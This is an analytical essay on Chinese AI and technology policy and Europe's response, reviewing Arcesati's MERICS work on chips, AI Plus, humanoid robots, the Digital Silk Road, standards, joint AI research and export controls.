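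By November much of that trade had stalled. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason. About 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

That is nearly as many AI chips, or accelerators, as Nvidia delivered to China in the first half of the year. The research firm IDC counted 678,000, down 44 percent from a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). IDC put Nvidia's market share at 34 percent and Huawei's at 28 percent, as TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) also reports. If those shares count chips rather than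 revenue, the whole market came to about 2 million chips (678,000 ÷ 0.34), and Huawei supplied about 560,000 of them. That would be almost three times as many in six months as it sold in all of 2024.

These figures are evidence against one forecast in the 2025 report. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi thought that Huawei's hold on SMIC would keep other Chinese designers from becoming real competitors. Yet companies other than Nvidia and Huawei held 38 percent of the market in IDC's count, and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, names Alibaba's chip subsidiary, Cambricon and Hygon among the domestic suppliers gaining ground. The main qualification is that the sales figures include both chips used to run models for users and chips used to train frontier models. Training is harder, and Nvidia still dominates it, according to Li.

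Chinese laboratories have also obtained American chips in other ways. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. Some of that training may have taken place in data centres abroad. In November Washington issued rules that bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres serving Chinese customers remotely. If the rules work, they will test China's self-reliance much more severely than the end of H200 sales, which Beijing had largely refused anyway.

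Chinese models have advanced a great deal since late 2024, when Arcesati's *China's AI future in a quest for geopolitical, computing and electric power* reported the general view that they were one to two years behind American ones. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the strongest closed American models by some months. Alibaba's Qwen family had reached nearly a billion downloads by August, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of regular use, but they show that developers around the world look at Chinese models.

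### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

Good models do not make an economy more productive unless people use them. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and to be everywhere by 2035. Arcesati discusses these targets in a comment of 26 February 2026, shortly before the National People's Congress took up the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets China's economic priorities to 2030.

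In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati reads the percentages as signals of where the leadership wants officials and companies to put effort and money, with the practical detail left to plans for particular sectors and provinces. This seems right, partly because a penetration rate means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. A government could get AI into 70 percent of new smartphones quite easily, but 70 percent of small factories would be harder. Even as signals, the percentages can do damage, because a local official who wants promotion may buy AI systems that nobody needs, much as cities built computing centres that stood idle.

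Arcesati expected the new plan to favour robots and other AI in physical machines, industrial and scientific uses of AI, and above all domestic semiconductors. She cited a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan in additional chip subsidies. She disputed the argument that selling advanced American chips to China would keep the country dependent on Nvidia. In her view, Beijing would allow foreign chips for the most demanding work and reserve much of the remaining market for Huawei and others until they caught up.

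The draft of the March 2026 plan bears out the first of these predictions, listing embodied AI among the top new industries. It also shows signs of greater official attention to job losses from AI, a concern that Arcesati had seen slowly entering official debate. Neither forecast was bold, since embodied AI had already appeared in the government's 2025 work report. Her prediction about chips was riskier, and the best evidence for it is what Beijing did afterwards with the H200s. Money may be the harder part. In the title of an April MERICS analysis, Andreas Mischer describes the 2026 budget as one that "prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances".

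Arcesati doubts that buying technology will be enough to make the plan work. State-owned companies and government offices can be rigid and not very skilled with computers, local governments are short of cash, and many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. In her late-2024 comment, she borrowed the term "diffusion deficit" from Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, who argues that China is worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it. She pointed to earlier "smart manufacturing" campaigns as a warning.

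Scott Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the plan could both create huge growth and speed up social unrest.

Arcesati also asks how to tell whether the plan has worked. She suggests that output per worker in each industry would be a better measure than the number of robots installed. It is better, because a robot can be installed without adding to output. But output per worker also rises when a factory dismisses half its staff and keeps production steady, and the average does not show what happened to the people who left. Anyone judging the plan would also need employment and wage figures, and a way to separate the effect of AI from that of other new machinery.

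### Robots and their supply chains

Embodied AI is AI built into machines that move and act, such as robots, drones and self-driving cars. In April 2026, MERICS published *Embodied AI*, a short study of the Chinese industry by Chang, Arcesati and their colleague Altynay Junusova. It draws on policy documents, company announcements, market data and research papers.

China is by far the world's largest market for industrial robots, and Chinese companies supplied over 57 percent of it in 2024, overtaking foreign suppliers for the first time. Most of these robots are fixed machines that repeat one task. Humanoids attract more attention but remain a tiny business. China made 12,800 of them in 2025, compared with 556,000 industrial robots. Its output was about 90 percent of the world's humanoids. Euronews (2026) gives similar figures, with just over 13,000 humanoids sold worldwide and 87 percent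 of deliveries made in China.

China's advantage in humanoid robots comes largely from electric cars. Carmakers already buy batteries, cameras and laser sensors in huge numbers, and robots can use the same parts. A Morgan Stanley study that the three analysts cite found that China has 63 percent of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid components. Counting companies can obscure serious gaps, however, and German and Japanese firms supply 90 percent of the special ball screws that let a robot position its limbs precisely. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China at 90 percent for the permanent magnets in motors but only 40 percent for precision bearings and position sensors.

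Nvidia is the larger dependency. Most major Chinese robot makers use its products, including the simulation software in which robots practise movements before trying them in the real world, and the Jetson modules that serve as a robot's onboard computer. US export controls have mostly targeted data centre chips rather than modules like these. Chang, Arcesati and Junusova warn that this could change as the modules become more powerful.

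Cost is another obstacle. Chinese humanoids sell for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. The brokerage Guotai Securities estimates that one is worth buying at up to 160,000 yuan, the cost of employing a worker for two years. This assumes that the robot does a whole worker's job, but the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, says that humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. That would halve the limit to 80,000 yuan, and even Unitree's G1, one of the cheapest at about 11,650 euros, would be slightly too expensive. Robots can also work nights, however, which would considerably raise the price worth paying.

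As of April 2026, most humanoid robots worked in small trials, carrying loads or sorting parts. Many of the dancing and kickboxing robots in company videos followed a script or a remote operator. To act on their own, robots increasingly rely on models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. American laboratories led this research. Training data were scarce everywhere because nobody has a record of physical movement comparable to the text on the internet.

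The study's main conclusion for European firms is that they could face a repeat of the electric car race, in which Chinese companies started with state support and cheap products and then made good ones. About 150 Chinese companies were making humanoid robots, and an official at the planning agency publicly warned of overcapacity. The car industry went through a similar phase, so a wave of bankruptcies would not prove that the policy had failed. The comparison is weaker on demand, because the uses of humanoids are less clear than those of cars were.

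### Applications or general intelligence?

Arcesati's February comment contrasts China's focus on applying AI in particular sectors with America's spending on superintelligence. Many others describe China the same way. *Open models and practical propagation*, from the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, describes Beijing as pursuing widespread adoption more than racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

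Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, thinks this is a serious misreading. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he argues that the party wants both breakthroughs and applications and expects each to support the other. Applications bring growth and political legitimacy, and breakthroughs give China a general intelligence under its own control. He points out that the 2017 national AI plan already mentioned theory for general AI. Beijing's city government and two ministries backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and the city adopted measures in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI". Shanghai launched a programme on several branches of AGI research in April 2025.

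Johnson shows convincingly that parts of the Chinese state fund research on AGI. His case that AGI is central to national strategy is weaker, because it depends on reading the term into texts that use other words. He concedes that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech on AI. He also argues that the AI Plus plan in effect makes "applied AGI" a national benchmark, because it builds on agents and foundation models. But he then calls the capabilities it covers "AGI-adjacent", and by that standard almost any ambitious plan for language models would count as a plan for AGI.

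Arcesati's own writing is less one-sided than this contrast suggests. Her 2024 brief mentions the city of Beijing's AGI partnership plan. In October 2025, she introduced a translation of *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the political economist Di Dongsheng. She wrote that the leadership "so far seems to favour" a pragmatic approach, but called Xi's belief that AI can fix the country's problems "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence. A summary of her March 2026 comment, *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call*, lists progress towards AGI as a possible aim. The embodied AI study also lists it, citing *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that China backs robots partly because it sees several routes to general intelligence besides large language models.

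The real disagreement is therefore about Beijing's priorities, and how China uses scarce chips is better evidence of them than vocabulary is. Johnson's view that applications and breakthroughs reinforce each other is plausible for money and talent, but a chip running a hospital's chatbot cannot train a frontier model at the same time. When Beijing first allowed H200 imports, it favoured companies that build foundation models, which fits Johnson's account. Later it left 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong, which a government that put the race to AGI above everything else would be very unlikely to do. Johnson could answer that Beijing wants AGI on Chinese hardware and will wait for it, but that would be closer to Arcesati's description than to his, because it would mean Beijing is not in much of a race.

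## Chinese technology abroad and how Europe should respond

Huawei and ZTE, China's two big makers of telecoms equipment, began expanding into developing countries in the late 1990s, long before the Chinese government gave such business a name in March 2015. That month, the planning agency and two ministries published a white paper that called for an "Information Silk Road" of cross-border optical cables and better satellite links, according to *China's Digital Silk Road* (Maria, 2024). The Digital Silk Road, as people now call it, is the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade deals abroad.

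Arcesati wrote about Chinese technology abroad in August 2019 with her colleagues Thomas Eder and Jacob Mardell, according to MERICS's *Belt and Road* page. Her own argument is clearest in *The Digital Silk Road is a development issue*, a MERICS comment from April 2020. Europeans were arguing about Huawei's role in their own 5G networks and about sales of surveillance cameras, and she thought they were neglecting what Chinese companies offered to countries with poor internet access.

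Huawei and ZTE built much of Africa's digital infrastructure with Chinese government loans worth billions of euros. In 2015 and 2017, Chinese finance for such infrastructure in Africa exceeded the combined funding from African governments, multilateral agencies and the G7 countries. Chinese digital services followed the infrastructure. The African Union opened a health monitoring room with ZTE technology in 2017, and Chinese shopping and payment platforms spread in Southeast Asia.

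The companies want customers, and the state helps them offer lower prices. State-owned banks gave firms such as Huawei and ZTE cheap credit lines of 20 to 30 billion dollars in the years before the Belt and Road Initiative, according to the Indian site CCAS. In return, Beijing gets diplomatic goodwill and a reputation as a leader in development. A company can be useful to Beijing without caring about these goals, since each network it sells creates demand for Chinese upgrades and maintenance. Arcesati also notes that several UN agencies had adopted the term "Digital Silk Road". Britain's development ministry commissioned a study that praised the programme, and two of the study's authors belonged to a think tank under China's State Council.

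She takes the benefits to recipient countries seriously, and suggests that the EU could learn from Chinese companies how to deliver affordable networks quickly. She also sees longer-term risks. Governments may adopt China's authoritarian approach to the internet along with its equipment. In the September 2020 MERICS chapter *Competing with China in the digital age*, she adds that packages of Chinese hardware and software could create digital ecosystems closed to European companies, but gives no example of a country where this had happened.

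It is also doubtful that Beijing directs much of this. *The Digital Silk Road between National Rhetoric and Provincial Ambitions* draws on 31 national and 130 provincial policy documents. The central government issued a series of policies early on and then largely dropped the subject, while provinces used the Digital Silk Road slogan to justify their own digital projects, mostly without success. This has little effect on Arcesati's account of who built and financed the networks. It is more of a problem for her claim that China was using the Digital Silk Road to spread its technical standards, because that would take more coordination than a slogan provides.

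### How a standard becomes influence

Technical standards often rely on patented inventions, so everyone who follows them pays the patent holders. *China's International Technology Standards Strategy and the Digital Silk Road* (Baark, 2021) explains that Chinese manufacturers have long had to budget for licences to Western intellectual property. A company also gains when a standard matches what it already makes, because only its competitors have to redesign their products.

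In her 2020 chapter, Arcesati calls Chinese participation in international standards bodies entirely normal but worries about the state's role. By 2019 China had signed 85 agreements on standards with 49 countries and regions along the Belt and Road, and cheap Chinese equipment gave those countries a reason to adopt Chinese specifications. If European firms had no say in drafting the specifications, they would be at a disadvantage in all those markets. The number of agreements is weak evidence that countries were adopting Chinese specifications, since a government can sign an agreement without adopting any.

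One of her examples is lithium, which is used in electric car batteries. China proposed a new international committee to write standards for it, and Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, called on Europeans to get more involved. Arcesati thought his call was timely. The International Organization for Standardization created a lithium committee in 2020, with a Chinese secretariat. Such a committee might agree on a method for measuring impurities. If battery makers then wrote that method into their contracts, refiners who already used it could sell to them immediately, while others would first have to pay for new tests and perhaps new equipment.

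That last step is an expectation, and Arcesati cites no price or sales data to support it. Chinese companies now make 65 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries, but their scale, state support and good products are enough to explain that share without the committee. When Beijing wanted to hold back foreign competitors in July 2025, it restricted exports of technology for extracting lithium and making battery cathodes, a much more direct method than setting a standard.

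Other specialists are less worried about China's influence on technical standards. *The tech standards that shape the future*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), acknowledges cases of coordinated Chinese voting but treats them as exceptions, and attributes much of China's influence to technical merit and economic power. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) finds China's strategies broadly similar to Western ones, apart from systematic state support.

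China also started from a low base. The European Chamber of Commerce in China put China's share of international technical standards at 1.8 percent, according to Reuters' *European business says technical standards new battleground for China, rest of world* (2021). That overall figure could hide a much larger share in a field like 5G, though, and DGAP describes China's footprint in standards work as growing. Arcesati mainly advised Europe to put more people and money into standards work, which makes sense whether China is manipulating the process or just participating more.

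### Counting joint research

*AI Entanglements*, published in November 2023 and updated in February 2024, is the most quantitative of Arcesati's studies on Europe. Arcesati, Chang, Hmaidi and Kai von Carnap wanted to know how much AI research Europeans and Chinese do together, and how much of it is dangerous.

Arcesati and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open database of scientific papers, with a long list of AI keywords, and kept the results that OpenAlex also classed as AI. Each paper had to date from 2017 to 2022 and have at least one author at an institution in China, including Hong Kong, and one in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland. They excluded papers with more than 20 authors because they were studying the strength of ties between institutions. They assigned company laboratories to the country of the parent firm, so Siemens China counts as German and Huawei Germany as Chinese.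 This means a paper by two researchers who both work in Beijing can count as "European-Chinese".

The search found 36,951 papers, almost half of them with British co-authors. Between 2017 and 2021, joint work with China rose from about 5 to about 10 percent of Europe's AI papers, and from 11 to 21 percent of Britain's. It rose only from 6 to 8 percent of China's, and even that overstates its importance there, because the data exclude papers in Chinese. About half the papers disclosed their funders, and 80 percent of those had Chinese funding. Going by these figures, Europe, and Britain above all, would probably lose more than China if the collaboration ended.

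The four researchers began their search for risky work by looking for partners that the Chinese military controls or has close ties with. They counted 16,386 papers with such partners, which they describe as roughly half of the total, though it is 44 percent. The papers they list for individual institutions add up to just under 14,000, so the 16,386 must include papers with partners missing from the list.

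About 10,000 of those listed papers involve the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of nominally civilian universities that supply the military with research and staff. The military's own top university, the National University of Defense Technology, accounts for 1,081. Many European papers with the Seven Sons concern medicine or the environment, so Arcesati and colleagues ran a second search that combined high-risk partners with keywords for biometric surveillance, cybersecurity, information operations and other military uses.

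Some of the results are alarming. In 2022 a researcher at the Bundeswehr University Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, published a paper with researchers from the People's Liberation Army's Information Engineering University on analysing remote sensing images. Researchers at Cranfield University in Britain and the Beijing Institute of Technology co-wrote a paper on missile guidance. Other examples are much less convincing. The list of work that could aid Chinese information operations includes a paper on swapping clothes between people in photographs and one on classifying fake news, which would be at least as useful for stopping disinformation. Officials can use keywords to decide which papers to read first, but someone still has to read them.

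### What a joint paper proves

Joint papers are fairly weak evidence that technology moved from Europe to China, partly because many of the authors at European institutions are probably Chinese citizens doing doctoral or postdoctoral research. Knowledge may also have moved from China to Europe, since computer vision, a field in which China is a leader, is among the most common subjects of joint papers. Joint papers receive more citations than purely European ones, which could mean that Chinese partners improve the work or that strong European groups attract Chinese partners more easily.

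The Chinese military can read a published European paper whether or not a Chinese scientist helped to write it. A research partner also gains experience from doing the work, including from the failures that nobody writes up. That experience may be the most valuable thing the partner gains, and counting papers can't measure it.

The case studies in *AI Entanglements* are better evidence of transfer. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation credits its brain atlas, one of China's most advanced projects linking AI and neuroscience, to a laboratory it founded with the French research institute Inria in 1997. The Institute of Automation has since worked extensively with the Chinese police. SynSense, which designs brain-inspired chips, grew out of the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich and received 200,000 euros of EU research money. It reportedly moved its headquarters to China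 in 2020, which a study of co-authorship alone would have missed. Its partners include a state-owned defence and surveillance conglomerate.

Arcesati and colleagues recommend that EU countries map their strengths and dependencies together, invest more in their own AI, and set up a body to advise researchers on Chinese partners. They also suggest narrow screening of staff in sensitive fields, a review of export controls on some AI software, and preparatory work on screening European investment in China. The advisory body is probably the best value for money, because advice costs little and doesn't hinder harmless projects. Arcesati and colleagues describe a speech recognition specialist approached by iFLYTEK, a Chinese company that builds monitoring tools for the police, and a mathematician who was about to invite a Chinese scientist working on killer drones. Both dropped the idea after security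 advice, though two anecdotes are limited evidence.

### The case for more cooperation

In di Carlo's December 2025 compendium, Wei Shen of Zhejiang University and Jun Lu of Tsinghua University argue for much wider scientific cooperation between Europe and China. They see the two research systems as complementary because Europe is strong in basic science and China in large-scale engineering, manufacturing and data. In their experience, European scientists value the scale of Chinese experiments, while Chinese scientists value European peer review and project management. They credit specific goals and clear rules for the success of Chinese work with the EU's Graphene Flagship and of a clean energy centre that ran until 2015.

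Shen and Lu acknowledge European worries about security and advise Chinese institutions to treat the new checks as a chance to show that they are responsible partners. They propose small pilot projects with third-party arbitration over intellectual property and agreed rules for sharing data, followed by larger programmes on climate, energy and health. These safeguards would help with a dispute over a patent or a hospital dataset. But Shen and Lu never discuss the military ties of Chinese universities, and a European dean could not use an arbitration clause to find out what a partner's other laboratories do.

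Arcesati and her co-authors agree that Europe benefits from working with China on AI. *AI Entanglements* warns that cutting ties would come at "grave costs", and mentions joint work on finding drugs, detecting cancer early and saving energy in 5G networks. Europe would also lose chances to work with China on AI safety, and the Chinese AI industry might become more closed in response. They accept that some knowledge will reach the Chinese military or police, because Europe could prevent all leakage only by ending cooperation.

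Policy has nevertheless become stricter. By 2026 the EU had excluded Chinese organisations from large parts of Horizon Europe, its main research programme. The exclusion saves Europe little money, because the Chinese government had paid for Chinese partners in EU projects since 2015. Both sides lose access to the joint work.

### From know-how to market access

In her 2020 chapter, Arcesati argued that Europe had more leverage than it realised. China needed European know-how in smart manufacturing and the industrial internet, and needed it more as the United States cut off supplies. Europe could therefore attach conditions to partnerships, such as fairer treatment of its companies in China. She also warned that Europe was losing ground fast. Each successful partnership weakens Europe's leverage by reducing China's need for European know-how.

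To use its leverage, Europe also needs to know what the other side lacks. In *Europe Must Beef Up China Intelligence or Accept US Bullying*, Arcesati proposes an EU office for technology assessment and more resources for the European Commission's research centre. Without its own view of the risks of selling a product to China, Europe has little basis for refusing American demands to stop selling it.

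In October 2025 China issued rules claiming authority over potentially any product in the world that contained Chinese rare earths (metals used in magnets and many electronic parts) or was made with related Chinese technology. *Export controls* had earlier described Beijing as gradually sharpening its controls instead of abruptly stopping exports. The licensing system fits that description, but the October rules were a very large step.

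In *Avoiding a race to the bottom*, Arcesati (2025) rejects two possible responses. Europe could restrict its high-tech exports until China relented, but national governments issue the licences and have struggled to coordinate even over Russia. Using export controls to put pressure on China would also turn a security tool into a bargaining chip. Alternatively, Europe could loosen controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, in exchange for rare earths, but it would then be helping the Chinese military in order to supply European armies.

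She recommends using access to the European market as leverage. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law for responding to economic pressure from other countries, allows duties, quotas and import licences, all areas where Brussels has strong powers. These measures would hurt China's economy, which relies on exports for growth. In 2020 she already wanted to make Chinese companies' access to Europe's digital market conditional, but as one measure among several. By 2025 she was calling the single market "the EU's strongest asset". Her support for judging research partnerships by their risk and for investing more at home has hardly changed.

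The EU-wide refusal rate that Arcesati cites is weak support for her claim that European technology still reaches China easily. According to Commission data, the EU refused licences for only 0.03 percent of its exports in 2022. That figure covers exports to the whole world, and most exports need no licence, so it is a poor measure of how often governments refuse sensitive sales to China. The French figures are better evidence, since the value of French dual-use licences for China doubled between 2022 and 2024, to around 16 percent of France's exports there.

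Victor De Decker, in di Carlo's compendium, would have Europe include export controls among the threats it makes, then negotiate international rules to limit everyone's use of them. Arcesati's approach of keeping security separate from bargaining is cleaner, but it stops Europe from bargaining with one of the few things China badly wants from it, the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML.

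China eased its controls, but ECFR's *Beijing hold'em* (March 2026) credits quick American counter-escalation and gives European diplomats no role. That account supports Arcesati's view that escalation works better than concessions, but it doesn't show that Europe, with 27 governments to persuade, could do the same.

### Chips, batteries and solar inverters

In her 2026 chapter on the EU, Arcesati describes how Europe depends on China for things it used to consider unimportant. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, over allegedly improper asset transfers. Beijing responded by blocking exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The company had been sending 70 to 80 percent of its silicon wafers to China for testing and packaging, so carmakers and suppliers, including Volkswagen and Bosch, had to cut or suspend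 production. Arcesati expects the dependence to grow. She cites a projected European shortfall of 12.7 million wafers a year by 2030, of which planned factories would cover less than half.

Europe is trying to get battery technology from Chinese companies in return for permission to build factories, as China once did with foreign carmakers. China's export controls now make this harder. Member states also compete for the same factories and negotiate separately, so a battery maker such as CATL can choose the country that asks for least. The Commission is trying to agree common conditions, which would use Europe's bargaining power better than 27 separate deals.

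Over 80 percent of Europe's solar inverters, which connect panels to the grid, come from China. Manufacturers need remote access to maintain them, and someone could in principle use that access to disrupt the power supply. Arcesati writes that Lithuania banned Chinese inverters in 2023, but the article she cites, from November 2024, reports a ban on remote Chinese access to solar, wind and storage devices. That is probably a better policy, because it deals with the most obvious danger and spares owners the cost of replacing equipment that works.

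The United States used to press Europeans to treat Chinese technology as a threat. Under Donald Trump, it has imposed tariffs on them while making concessions to Beijing on technology. Arcesati thinks this makes it harder and more expensive for Europe to reduce its dependence on China but will not change how European governments judge the risks. After talking to officials in Brussels, she was less sure that they would act on that judgement in time.
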